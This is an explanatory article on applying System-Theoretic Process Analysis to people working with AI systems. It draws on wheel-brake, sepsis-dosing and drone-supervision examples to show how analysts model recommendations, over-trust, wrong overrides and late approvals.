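# Applying System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to people working with AI systems

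## What STPA is and how its four steps work

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means working out how a system could do harm while engineers can still change it. Nancy Leveson of MIT developed it in the early 2000s, and it is now widely used in aviation, defence and car making. STPA treats harm as the result of inadequate control, which can occur even when no part has failed. This makes it a natural candidate for analysing work that a person shares with an AI system, because the person may follow a bad recommendation or reject a good one even when nothing is broken.

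STPA was developed because older methods did not suit newer machines. Engineers using those methods look for chains of failures. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, argued that this leaves little room for complex human decisions, software errors or the organisation around the machine. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, put more weight on the people. She wrote that operators once controlled machinery directly by following a procedure, but now mostly supervise the automation that controls it, and make mistakes because they are confused about the system's state. She expects AI to make this confusion worse in process plants.

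### Accidents in which nothing breaks

STPA is based on an accident model, a set of assumptions about why accidents happen, which Leveson called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, safety means keeping a system's behaviour within limits, and losses result when the controls that should enforce those limits are inadequate. This can happen when a part fails, but also when working parts interact in a way that nobody planned for.

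The loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows the second way. Engines slowed its descent, and its computer had to shut them down when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. But the legs shook when they unfolded, high above the ground, and the sensors registered the shaking. According to Thomas (2024) in *STPA Introduction*, the vibration was within its design limits, the sensors sent a signal as required, and the computer shut down the engines as specified. Testing any one part would therefore have found no fault. The lander hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), the main guide to the method, adds that the engines stopped 40 metres up and that the software requirements did not mention the false signals.

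The lander also illustrates most of STPA's terms. A controller is a person, program or organisation that makes decisions and issues control actions. Here the controller was the computer, and the control action was its command to stop the engines. Feedback is the information that comes back to the controller, such as the signal from the lander's legs. The process model is the controller's representation of the thing it controls, also called a mental model when the controller is a person. In software it may be only a stored variable, and the lander's had switched to "on the ground".

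### Step one: losses and hazards

STPA starts from losses, which are outcomes the system's stakeholders will not accept. These usually include death and injury, but stakeholders can also count a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a component or a cause such as "human error" at this point, because that would prejudge the analysis.

Analysts next identify the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. The *Handbook* illustrates the difference between a hazard and a loss with a nuclear plant. The plant's engineers can control a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Whether it kills anyone depends partly on the wind and on how near the closest town is, which the engineers can't control.

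Several common entries in hazard lists are not hazards. "Aircraft in flight" precedes every mid-air collision, but nobody wants to prevent it. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard and belongs in a later step. Hazards should also be described without the word "unsafe", because the list is meant to define what unsafe means. Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping to about seven to ten hazards and splitting them into sub-hazards where a large project needs more detail.

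Each hazard then yields a system-level constraint, a condition that the system must meet to prevent the hazard. The analyst simply inverts the wording:

- **Hazard:** Aircraft violate minimum separation standards.
- **System-level constraint:** Aircraft must satisfy minimum separation standards from other aircraft and objects.

A second kind of system-level constraint applies when the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if two aircraft come too close, something must detect it and prevent a collision. Analysts deliberately avoid naming a particular device in the constraint, because writing "install a collision avoidance system" at this stage may rule out a better design.

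### Step two: the control structure

The analyst now draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Control actions point down and feedback points up, so a higher position means more authority. In the *Handbook*'s running example, an aircraft's wheel brakes, the flight crew is at the top, the brake system control unit (BSCU) is below it, and the brakes are at the bottom. The BSCU is a computer whose Autobrake function applies the brakes on landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff. The crew can arm the unit, switch it off, or bypass it and brake manually.

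Analysts can use each controller's responsibilities to work out the feedback arrows. For example, the crew has to switch off the BSCU if it malfunctions, so the design needs some way to show them BSCU faults. Similarly, the BSCU needs wheel speeds to detect a skid.

Drawing the diagram can expose flaws before any further analysis. A controller may have the authority to act but receive no feedback, or two controllers may be able to send conflicting commands to the same device with no way to detect the conflict.

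The arrows in the diagram show which control and feedback channels exist, not how well they work. Air traffic controllers have authority over pilots, for example, but a pilot may disobey an instruction in order to keep the flight safe. Feedback may also be inaccurate or fail to arrive. The next two steps deal with what can go wrong in these channels.

### Step three: unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that leads to a hazard in a stated context. The hazard can come from not giving the action, giving it, giving it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continuing it for too long or stopping it too soon. The *Handbook* applies these four categories to both the automation and the crew.

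| How the action is unsafe | Autobrake: apply the brakes | Flight crew: switch off the BSCU |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Autobrake does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it | The crew leaves the BSCU on when the braking system behaves abnormally |
| Given | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | The crew switches the BSCU off when it is working normally and the aircraft needs its anti-skid function |
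| Mistimed | Autobrake brakes too long after touchdown | The crew switches the BSCU off before it has finished braking |
| Wrong duration | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Does not apply, since switching off has no duration |

The crew's second entry is a wrong override, in which one controller cancels another's safe action. The "given" row also includes actions of the wrong size or direction, such as braking too weakly or braking harder on one side. Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete and that every other case is a subdivision of one of them.

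The *Handbook* prescribes a form for writing each UCA down. A complete sentence has five parts, as in this one:

*BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during a normal takeoff [H-4.3].*

"BSCU Autobrake" is the source, meaning the controller that acts. "Provides" is the type, "brake command" is the control action, and "during a normal takeoff" is the context. The bracket links the sentence to a hazard, in this case deceleration after V1, the speed beyond which a crew can no longer safely abandon a takeoff.

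The context is the part that beginners tend to lose. Leveson and Thomas give this as a badly formed UCA:

- **Incorrect:** BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command resulting in a collision.
- **Correct:** BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during normal takeoff [H-4.3].

The incorrect version gives an outcome where the context should be, so a designer can't learn from it when the brakes must stay off. A subtler mistake is to write that Autobrake brakes "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". That belief is one possible cause of the UCA, and there may be others. The context has to describe the true state of the world, and analysts consider mistaken beliefs in step four.

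STPA assumes the worst case at every step, so analysts keep a UCA on the list even when a safeguard already exists. For example, the crew can brake by hand if Autobrake does nothing, but they may not react in time, and nobody would design Autobrake to do nothing just because the crew can brake.

Inverting a UCA gives a controller constraint, which applies to one controller, whereas a system-level constraint applies to the whole system. The sentence above becomes *BSCU Autobrake must not provide Brake command during a normal takeoff.* The mistimed case becomes a requirement to brake within a certain number of seconds after touchdown. The *Handbook* leaves the number blank for engineers to fill in once they know the aircraft.

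### Step four: loss scenarios

A loss scenario explains why a UCA would occur, or why a safe control action would not take effect. For the first kind, the analyst works backwards from the UCA. For example, Autobrake might not brake after landing because its process model still has the aircraft in the air. This could happen on a wet runway if the wheels skim over the water and turn too slowly to register a touchdown. In the second kind, Autobrake correctly sends the signal to brake, but the aircraft does not slow because hydraulic pressure is low, or because someone had earlier put the brakes into a mode that bypasses the BSCU.

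Leveson and Thomas describe the most common mistake as listing factors ("wheel speed sensor failure", "loss of power") instead of writing scenarios. A list doesn't show how the factors combine. *Discussion of Some FAQ Submitted by Workshop Attendees* (Leveson, 2024) gives an example of what such a list would miss. A tank has two relief valves, the second a backup for the first. Pressure rises, and the operator tells the software to open the first valve. The software sends the command and immediately updates its process model to "open", but the valve has stuck. The operator sees a report that the valve is open and leaves the backup shut, and the tank explodes. The backup was there for exactly this failure, but it went unused because the software reported its own command as if it were the result. Someone who classified the accident as "operator error" would probably retrain the operator, but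 measuring the valve's position is a more promising repair.

Step four has been the least structured of the four, and newcomers can get stuck on it. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, proposes a tighter version that sorts scenarios by where in the control loop things first go wrong:

1. The controller receives correct information and still acts unsafely.
2. The controller acts unsafely because its feedback or other input is inadequate.
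3. The controller issues a safe command, which goes astray on its way to the controlled process.
4. The command arrives, and the process does not respond as it should.

The Mars Polar Lander is an example of the second class. Analysts begin with a few broad scenarios of each class and look for a design change that would address them. They add detail only where they can't find one. Thomas concedes that the extra rules take longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer.

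### Traceability from loss to constraint

Every item in an STPA carries the label of the item it came from. For the takeoff example the chain runs as follows.

| Item | Content | Traces to |
|---|---|---|
| Loss L-1 | Death or injury | |
| Hazard H-4 | An aircraft on the ground comes too close to other objects | L-1 |
| Sub-hazard H-4.3 | The aircraft decelerates after V1 during takeoff | H-4 |
| UCA-2 | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | H-4.3 |
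| Controller constraint C-2 | Autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff | UCA-2 |

The links need not be one to one. A hazard can lead to several losses, and one constraint may guard against several hazards. Loss scenarios are linked to their UCAs in the same way, and design changes, test cases and operating procedures are linked to the scenarios.

With these labels, an engineer who wants to drop a constraint can see which loss it protects against, and one who changes the design can find the parts of the analysis to redo. If an analyst finds a plainly dangerous UCA that links to no hazard on the list, the list is probably missing a hazard, and the analyst goes back to step one.

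### What STPA does not produce

STPA does not produce probabilities. After all four steps, an analyst can say that Autobrake must not brake during takeoff and explain why it might, but not how often it will. Leveson's chapter on the method in *An STPA Primer* (2013) explains that to estimate the probability of an accident in a complex system, analysts have to leave out causes that are not random or have no data. The resulting estimate can reassure people enough that they leave design flaws unfixed. Engineers can measure how quickly a valve wears out, but a missing line in a software specification has no such rate because it is there on every flight.

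Leveson goes further in her answers to workshop questions, writing that probabilistic risk assessment "almost surely does not" work. The argument about software shows only that a total for the whole system would be incomplete. It doesn't make failure rates for pumps and valves any less useful. Her slides support the broader claim mainly with anecdotes and people's known biases in estimating risk.

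Because STPA doesn't assign likelihoods, a design team needs another way to rank scenarios when a large analysis produces more than it can deal with at once. Leveson suggests ranking them by how far engineers can control or mitigate each one. Leveson and Thomas suggest using the losses the scenarios can lead to, which stakeholders can rank by importance.

STPA also provides no proof that an analysis is complete. The four UCA types may cover every way a control action can be unsafe, but people still choose the losses, draw the control structure and think of the contexts. *An STPA Primer* notes that human review remains necessary because there is no formal model of the entire system to check their list against. A constraint also states only what must hold, so design and testing are needed to determine whether a given interlock, warning or training course makes it hold.

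## How a person and an AI system are modelled as controllers

In the wheel-brake example, the flight crew has authority over the brake computer, so the direction of the arrows between them is clear. An AI system that recommends a drug dose is harder to place. It can't give orders, and a clinician can ignore it, but it chooses a specific dose to meet a goal, which is much of what a controller does. Where the analyst puts it in the control structure affects which unsafe control actions the analysis lists and which controller each one belongs to.

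### Whether a recommendation is feedback or a control action

The *STPA Handbook* gives several ways to tell control from feedback. A controller makes purposeful decisions to achieve a goal. It has authority over, and typically supervises, whatever is below it. An action is not control just because it triggers a response. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control react, but the declaration is feedback because the pilot has no authority over air traffic control.

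These criteria lead to different conclusions about whether a dose recommender is a controller. The software chooses doses to reach a goal, such as the patient's survival, and monitors the patient's readings, so it resembles a controller. But it has no authority to make the clinician comply. The same difficulty appears in a footnote in the *STPA Handbook* about TCAS, the cockpit system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. Pilots must follow those instructions, so "in some respects" TCAS controls the pilots. But the pilots also enter the settings that determine how TCAS generates its instructions.

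If the analyst draws the recommendation as feedback, with an arrow going up to the clinician, the analysis centres on the clinician's decision. Accepting a wrong dose and rejecting a right one are both UCAs of the clinician, and in step four the analyst considers how the feedback could be wrong, late or missing. However, the AI system has no UCAs of its own, so nothing prompts the analyst to work out when recommending a large dose is dangerous, or what picture of the patient would lead the software to recommend one.

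If the recommendation is instead modelled as a control action, with an arrow down to the clinician, the table gains entries such as "AI system recommends the maximum dose when blood pressure is already high". Each entry needs its own loss scenarios, such as old readings or unsuitable training data. A clinician who rejects a correct dose also appears, as the reason a safe command had no effect. However, this version makes a clinician who accepts a wrong dose look like someone who merely obeyed, and it leaves out the clinician's power to correct the software or switch it off.

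Analysts can include both relationships, though this makes the diagram busier. The clinician then has authority over the AI system and can accept or override its proposals, while the AI system has its own control action, "recommend dose", and its own process model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) has a UCA table of this kind, which gives an AI model its own rows and also lists human interventions against a model that is working normally.

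According to the *STPA Handbook*, mistakes about who controls whom usually have little effect on the results. An analyst who labels a control action as feedback will miss the cases where it is absent or late in step three, but will find them in step four as absent or late feedback. This argument is convincing for a wheel-speed signal but less so for an AI recommendation, because an analyst who has written "the feedback was wrong" still has to explain why. For a trained model, that explanation can take as much work as analysing another controller, and a team short of time may never get to it.

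A recommendation can also gain authority without any change to the software. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports interviews with clinicians about emergency decision support that could present information alone or add a recommendation. One participant said a "medium risk" label would leave them wondering whether the system was recommending the treatment. Participants wanted to be able to ignore advice they thought was wrong, but worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with it, especially if the patient's record contained the recommendation. If a hospital stores every recommendation and makes clinicians justify each departure, the advice has some of the force of an order. The downward arrow then belongs in the diagram, even if the manufacturer describes the product as advisory.

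### How a person forms a belief and chooses an action

Analysts also need to describe how the person makes decisions. The *STPA Handbook* divides a human controller's process model into mental models of the controlled process, the automation, the environment and other controllers. For example, a clinician can understand the patient's condition correctly but wrongly assume that the software has already taken the latest blood test into account.

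Several MIT researchers have developed this part of the method. In *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, Montes (2016) has the analyst consider whether information is available to the person, whether the person detects it, how it changes their process model, how they select an action and how they carry it out. Montes also includes equipment design and the organisation's influence as external factors that affect the person.

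France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, focus on why an unsafe action may have seemed appropriate at the time. Their example is Air France 447, an airliner that stalled and crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off when a speed probe iced over, and the flight controls changed to a mode without stall protection. A pilot who believed the protection was still working would have had less reason to worry about raising the nose. France's MIT thesis on the same extension to STPA, *Engineering for humans*, also uses it to compare how different designs would affect safety through the operator's behaviour.

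The most detailed version comes from Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, which adapts Thomas's general model of a controller to people in three ways:

- **Information processing:** Engineers can program software to use every value it receives, but people can attend to only some of what is in front of them.
- **Mental model:** Experience and training keep changing what a person believes about the system, whereas a program's process model may be fixed.
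- **Current goal:** Software responds differently in different modes. People respond differently depending on what they are trying to achieve, so two clinicians with the same information may choose different treatments if one of them is trying to cut costs.

The model also includes the person's responsibilities, how they make decisions, and the instructions and information they receive from others. Decisions can be rule-based, where the person matches the situation to a familiar response, or knowledge-based, where they reason about a new problem. A clinician following a familiar rule may not notice that the patient is an exception to it.

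Harrington turns each part of the model into scenario templates for engineers with little training in human factors. Three of them describe mistakes that even careful, well-trained people can make. In one, a person who is supposed to verify an input rarely finds an error, and starts skipping the check to save time. In another, a person compares two inputs that seem independent but are related, so that if one is wrong the other is too. In the third, a person carries out an unsafe instruction because questioning earlier instructions had gone badly.

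The templates only help analysts think of scenarios. The *STPA Handbook* warns that its own list of reasons for faulty mental models is far from exhaustive, and recommends involving human factors experts. Templates may help a team without one, but someone still has to judge which scenarios are plausible in a particular ward or cockpit.

### Why over-trust is usually a cause

Over-trust means relying on an AI output more than its reliability in that situation warrants. It belongs in the loss scenario, as one possible reason for a UCA, and not in the UCA table. The entry "clinician over-trusts the AI system" contains neither a control action nor the context that makes one unsafe. A clinician who over-trusts the software will still give the right dose whenever the software is right. The UCA in this case is "clinician accepts the dose when it is too high for this patient".

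In *STPA intro*, Thomas (2020) gives an example from flying in which the unsafe control action (UCA) is that the pilot commands the nose up at low airspeed. The pilot might do this because they believe the autothrottle, which sets engine power, will "wake up" and add thrust, but they have too little feedback to tell whether it will. Writing only "pilot over-trusts the autothrottle" would hide this lack of feedback, which a display showing whether the autothrottle will respond could fix.

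Researchers who study how people use AI make a similar distinction. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines overreliance as accepting an AI system's output when it is incorrect, or delegating a decision to the system when that is inappropriate. It distinguishes overreliance from trust. Too much trust may produce overreliance, but so may a simple error or a wish to avoid responsibility. Overreliance in this sense is close to a UCA because it is something the person does.

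Over-trust comes closest to being a control action when a person delegates a task to the AI system. For example, if clinicians can let the software give doses without approval, then switching that mode on for a patient whom the software can't treat safely is an unsafe control action (UCA). Over-trust is only one possible explanation for that action, alongside a heavy workload or a badly labelled switch.

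### A constructed example: recommending sepsis doses

The following example is hypothetical. Sepsis is a severe infection that makes organs fail. Clinicians in intensive care treat the resulting low blood pressure with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. An AI system reads the patient's record and recommends a dose of each. The patient receives no new dose until the clinician accepts or overrides the recommendation.

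The loss is a patient's death or injury. There are two hazards:

- **H-1:** The patient's blood pressure is too low to supply the organs.
- **H-2:** The patient receives more fluid or vasopressor than the body can tolerate.

The clinician's UCAs include the following.

| Label | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Clinician accepts the dose when it is too high for this patient | H-2 |
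| UCA-2 | Clinician accepts the dose when it is too low for this patient | H-1 |
| UCA-3 | Clinician overrides the dose when it is right for this patient and the replacement is not | H-1, H-2 |
| UCA-4 | Clinician accepts a right dose too late, more than a set number of minutes after blood pressure falls below its target | H-1 |
| UCA-5 | Clinician continues a dose too long after blood pressure has recovered | H-2 |

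UCA-3 is a wrong override. Its last few words are needed because more than one dose may be safe, and swapping one safe dose for another does no harm. UCA-4 depends on how the software works. If the software gave each new dose automatically unless the clinician stopped it, a slow decision could leave the patient on a wrong dose rather than waiting for a right one.

Inverting UCA-1 gives the constraint "clinician must not accept the dose when it is too high for this patient". The constraint is correct but of little use at the bedside, since a clinician who knew the dose was too high would not accept it. Designers need the loss scenarios to find constraints they can act on.

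| Scenario | Loss scenario | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A (UCA-1) | The recommendations have been right for weeks, so the clinician no longer checks how much fluid the patient is already carrying. Today it is too much. | Workflow: the clinician must review the fluid balance before accepting a dose above a set limit. |
| B (UCA-1) | The software used a blood pressure reading from before the last dose took effect. The clinician assumes it used the latest one. | Interface: the screen must show the time of each reading and mark the recommendation as out of date when a newer one arrives. |
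| C (UCA-1) | The clinician doubts the dose and compares it with a second tool, which agrees. Both tools used the same wrong entry in the record. | Interface: the screen must show which data the two tools share. |
| D (UCA-1) | The clinician doubts the dose but accepts it, because every override needs a written justification and other patients are waiting. | Organisation: the hospital must not make overriding a dose slower or riskier for the clinician than accepting it. |
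| E (UCA-3) | The software detects a gradual decline and recommends an unusually high dose without giving a reason. After two bad recommendations last week, the clinician returns to the usual dose. | Interface: the screen must show the readings behind any unusual recommendation. |
| F (UCA-4) | Two clinicians share the patient, and each thinks the other has already responded. | Workflow: one named clinician must be responsible for the decision at any time. |

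Only scenario A clearly involves over-trust. In B the clinician has a false belief about the software's data, and in C and D the clinician is suspicious of the dose from the start. Training staff to be more sceptical might help with A, but it would do little for B, C or D and could make E more likely.

The table covers only the clinician, and a full analysis would also cover the AI system in the same way. The AI system's UCAs would include recommending the maximum vasopressor dose when blood pressure is already high, and scenario B would be described as a flaw in the system's process model of the patient.

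### What a study of real sepsis software measured

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, studied real software of this kind, the AI Clinician. It had learned from past intensive-care records which doses to recommend, with a reward when a patient survived for 90 days and a penalty when the patient died. The researchers didn't use STPA. They used AMLAS, a method for assuring the safety of machine-learning components, and defined four dangerous decisions:

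- giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with high blood pressure
- giving no fluid to a patient who has low blood pressure and probably too little fluid
- giving the maximum fluid dose to a patient who has normal blood pressure and probably too much fluid already

Each item combines an action with a context, so an STPA analyst could easily rewrite it as a UCA. None of the items is about acting too late.

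Festor and colleagues then counted these decisions in 984,269 data points from patient records. Clinicians had made 21,489 such decisions, and the software would have made 20,079. After the team retrained the software with an extra penalty for each dangerous decision, it would have made 18,929, or 12% fewer than the clinicians.

Some decisions counted as dangerous may have been sensible. Clinicians who left low blood pressure untreated tended to have patients who were less ill in other ways, and Festor and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have chosen to tolerate it. They also note that some patients, such as those with a brain injury, may need high blood pressure. For these patients, rejecting a recommendation to lower it could be the right decision.

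The study compared the software's choices with those clinicians had made on their own. It did not test what clinicians do when they see a recommendation. The figure of 18,929 therefore applies to software whose recommendations are all carried out. A hospital that wants to use the software as an adviser also needs to know how many dangerous recommendations its clinicians would catch and how many good ones they would reject.

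### Why error rates cannot simply be multiplied

One way to estimate how a person and an AI system will do together is to multiply their error rates. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that safety tests should judge the pair, because a hazard gets through only if both of them miss it. In one of the paper's examples, a person catches 80% of hazards and a weak AI system catches 60%. They would then both miss

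0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

or 8% of hazards, compared with 20% for the person alone.

This multiplication assumes that the two sets of errors are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to miss a hazard when the AI system misses it too. Suppose instead that the person takes the software's silence as a sign that all is well, and misses half of the hazards that it misses. The result becomes

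0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20

which is the same 20% that the person would have missed alone. The entire benefit of the AI system has disappeared. If the person misses more than half of its errors, the pair does worse than the person would have done unaided.

Radpour recognises the problem and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case. These arise, for example, when people defer uncritically to wrong outputs. But the paper also holds that the errors of an AI system used for advice or auditing remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention. The sepsis example gives reasons to doubt this for advice. In scenario A the clinician stops checking because the software is usually right, and in scenario C the check relies on the same bad data. Both make the clinician more likely to miss what the software missed. The assumption is more plausible for an audit, in which the software checks a decision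 the clinician has already made.

The 8% figure also assumes that the person acts on every hazard the AI system correctly identifies, so it leaves out wrong overrides. A fuller calculation needs three quantities. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI system is wrong, *m* the share of its wrong outputs that the person accepts, and *w* the share of its right outputs that the person wrongly overrides. The share of cases that end badly is then

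*em* + (1 − *e*)*w*

The first term counts wrong acceptances and the second counts wrong overrides. The 8% figure comes from setting *w* to zero and *m* to the person's unaided error rate of 20%. Experiments on how clinicians respond to AI advice can provide better values for *w* and *m*.

### When two constraints conflict

A safeguard that reduces *m* may increase *w*. Suppose the imaginary sepsis software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. The hospital introduces a forced second look, which makes clinicians stop and reconsider before they accept a dose. These invented figures show a possible result.

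| | Without second look | With second look |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances, out of 50 wrong recommendations | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong overrides, out of 950 right recommendations | 95 | 114 |
| Total | 125 | 129 |

The second look reduces the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians accept from 60% to 30%, and raises the share of right recommendations that they override from 10% to 12%. Total errors still rise by four, because there are 19 right recommendations for every wrong one. At these percentages, the second look would reduce total errors only if the software were wrong in more than 6.25% of cases. A safeguard that reduces errors with a poor AI system can therefore increase them as the system improves.

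The total counts every error equally, but some errors may do more harm than others. In this example, the hospital avoids 15 wrong acceptances but makes 19 more wrong overrides. That is worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does, on average, more than about 1.27 times (19 divided by 15) as much harm as a wrong override. The second look also takes time, so it could make more decisions late.

STPA alone can't determine whether the second look is an improvement. It produces separate constraints against accepting wrong doses, overriding right ones and deciding late, but it can't weigh them against each other. Ranking the losses by importance doesn't help, since all three errors lead to the same loss. The hospital would have to measure what happens to patients. Counting acceptances and overrides more carefully might not be enough. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025)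 argues that measures of trust and reliance can miss whether AI is useful to clinicians.

A second look makes clinicians more reluctant to accept any recommendation, right or wrong. Showing the time of each reading, as in scenario B, gives them a way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, so it could reduce wrong acceptances without causing as many wrong overrides.

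## Operators supervising automation: drones and ships

In the sepsis example, a clinician accepts or overrides one dose at a time for one patient. An operator supervising several drones makes the same kind of choice, but the drones keep moving while the operator thinks, so a good plan can become a bad one before the operator responds. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) uses STPA to analyse a system in which software plans for the whole fleet and one operator approves or denies each plan.

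Operators supervise automated vehicles instead of controlling each one directly because human attention is limited. Johnson and colleagues cite studies from 2007 in which one person could directly control four or five vehicles but supervise about 12. They analysed an abstract design instead of a particular product so that designers could use the results early. They also objected to relying on simulation alone, because a simulator reveals only the problems it was set up to test, and simulation studies often assume that the automation is reliable.

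### Three levels of control

The losses are a failed mission, a death or permanently disabling injury, and damage to drones or equipment. The published hazards are drones not completing their mission, a drone's structure failing, and drones flying too close together or too far apart. Because a failed mission counts as a loss, doing nothing can be hazardous even when every drone is flying safely.

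The control structure has three controllers above the drones' physical parts.

| Controller | Responsibilities | Process models | Control actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | State what the mission is meant to achieve; ensure that the system's actions fit the mission | The fleet controller; the drones; the environment and mission | Mission intent; approve or deny a plan |
| Fleet controller (software) | Monitor the operator's inputs, the drones, the environment and the mission; coordinate the drones; deliver approved plans to them | The drones; the environment and mission | Mission tasks |
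| Flight controller (software) | Control the drone's position, attitude and path; run its mission equipment; carry out its tasks | The drone; the environment and mission | Flight, propulsion and equipment commands |

Feedback goes the other way. Each drone's parts report their condition to its flight controller, the drones report theirs to the fleet controller, and the fleet controller sends the operator the fleet's status and the plans it proposes.

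The proposed plan is therefore feedback in this diagram, so the fleet controller has no UCA for proposing a bad one. The same is true of a dose recommendation drawn as feedback. Bad plans appear only in step four, which lists the fleet controller generating an infeasible plan as one cause but doesn't explain why the software would do so.

The operator has a mental model of the fleet controller. The fleet controller monitors what the operator enters but has no process model of the operator, and nothing in the diagram represents how busy the operator is or how long a review takes.

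### Withheld, wrong and late approvals

Johnson and colleagues list three UCAs for the command "approve":

- **Not given:** The operator does not approve a plan that meets the flight or mission objectives.
- **Given:** The operator approves a plan that does not meet them.
- **Mistimed:** The operator approves a plan too late, when it will no longer meet them.

All three link to all three hazards. The first, withholding approval, may leave drones waiting for an answer until they miss their mission or end up too far apart. It is the easiest to overlook because it looks cautious.

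"Deny" is a separate control action with its own UCAs, which the paper does not list. An operator who denies a good plan wrongly overrides the software, while one who never answers has only failed to approve the plan. Designers need to handle these cases differently. A denial is an instruction to replan, but when the operator doesn't answer, the software needs a rule for whether to wait, make a new plan or go ahead.

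The fourth type, wrong duration, does not apply because approval is a discrete command, which the operator gives once and cannot hold for too long. The *STPA Handbook* tells analysts to check every entry they mark "not applicable", and its brake example shows why such an entry is often harmless. If a crew leaves the brake computer off for too long, the analyst will find the problem under another command, as a failure to switch the computer back on.

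An approved plan has no obvious counterpart of that kind. Its effects last until the drones finish it, and the diagram shows no command to cancel it, unless a new statement of mission intent would do so. A plan that stays in force too long therefore appears only in step four. Adding "cancel plan" as a control action would bring it into step three, where an analyst would ask what happens if the operator cancels too late. (The same question arises when someone has to shut down an AI coding agent.)

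### Why an approval comes too late

The full analysis produced 130 loss scenarios. The paper prints three, all for the late approval.

In one scenario, the operator doesn't know that a plan has become urgent. The plan was not urgent when the fleet controller sent it, but conditions changed while it waited, and the system has no way to alert the operator. Johnson and colleagues recommend adding an alert. They leave the designers to decide how to alert the operator and how feedback for urgent tasks should differ from feedback for other tasks.

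Observations of real operators suggest that these questions matter as much as the recommendation. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) reports observations from a five-day certification course at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, where trainees managed up to three drones in simulation and in flight. Messages such as "new detection" were useful but sometimes overwhelmed the trainees, who then missed cues or responded late. An urgency alert that arrives among many others could therefore cause the delay it is meant to prevent. Stensrud and colleagues suggest filtering alerts and ranking them by priority. They used a version of STPA extended to coordination, which also covers teams whose members exchange authority during a mission. They conclude that the resulting constraints and training directly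 improved coordination, but they report no comparison of operators with and without the changes.

In another scenario, the fleet controller updates its proposal so often that the operator can't finish assessing one version before the next arrives. The software has no process model of the operator, so it has no estimate of how long a review takes and can't detect that it is replanning too fast. The recommendation is that the system must not update so constantly that the operator can't give any input.

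Freezing each proposal for, say, 30 seconds while the operator reads it could cause the UCA it is meant to prevent, because the situation may change in that time and the operator would then approve an outdated plan. Johnson and colleagues tell designers to apply STPA again after each change, to check that it has not introduced a new hazard.

The last published scenario is about the time between approval and execution, during which the plan stops fitting the mission. They give five possible reasons:

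- The design lets the operator approve plans far in advance.
- Interference or degraded equipment delays the command on its way to the drones.
- The operator cannot change a plan after approving it.
- The fleet controller generated an infeasible plan.
- Nothing detects changes that invalidate a plan the operator has already approved.

This scenario does not fit well under "approves too late", because the operator may have approved promptly. Approving sooner would not help with a delayed command, and approving too far ahead is one of the scenario's causes. A designer who responds to the UCA by pressing operators to answer faster could make this scenario more likely.

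The paper gives no separate recommendation for this gap, but most of the questions under its replanning recommendation apply here. They include which controller must ensure that a command is still appropriate if time passes before execution, which one keeps track of completed tasks, and when an operator may or may not approve a plan in advance. One possible answer, which is not in the paper, is that the fleet controller must check an approved plan against current conditions just before execution and return it to the operator if it no longer fits. That would close the gap, but the operator would have more plans to review.

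None of the three scenarios describes an operator who has all the right information but still approves a plan late. This seems likely when one person supervises a dozen drones, for instance if two urgent plans arrive together. The other 127 scenarios may well cover this case. It falls into the first of the four classes in the structured version of step four. Finding causes for it need not take long, since Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, reports that experts on one real project suggested several for a scenario of this class in under 15 minutes.

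### What the totals show

The 130 scenarios led to 65 design recommendations and 64 questions, so the method can produce a lot of material from a simple diagram, before anyone has designed a screen or chosen a drone.

The totals are much weaker evidence of how dangerous the system is or how thorough the analysts were. An analyst could count the gap between approval and execution as one scenario or divide it into five. A better analysis may even have a lower total. Thomas reports that writing scenarios in the more structured way reduces repetition and shortens documents, while still uncovering cases that earlier analyses had overlooked.

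Totals also depend on who draws the control structure. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) observes that analysts with different perspectives draw different structures, which significantly affects the outcome because every later step builds on the diagram. This observation comes from one project, which did not compare independent analysts.

The number of recommendations that would change anything is a more useful measure. In *Systems-theoretic process analysis of small unmanned aerial system use*, Folse (2017) applied STPA to the testing of small drones at Edwards Air Force Base in California and made 141 safety recommendations. Folse then compared the analysis with the base's existing guidance and identified nine action items that would improve the current system. Nine out of 141 isn't a success rate, because one action item may combine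 several recommendations. The comparison still suggests that much of a long list can repeat what an organisation already requires. Johnson and colleagues had no existing rules to compare with because their system was abstract.

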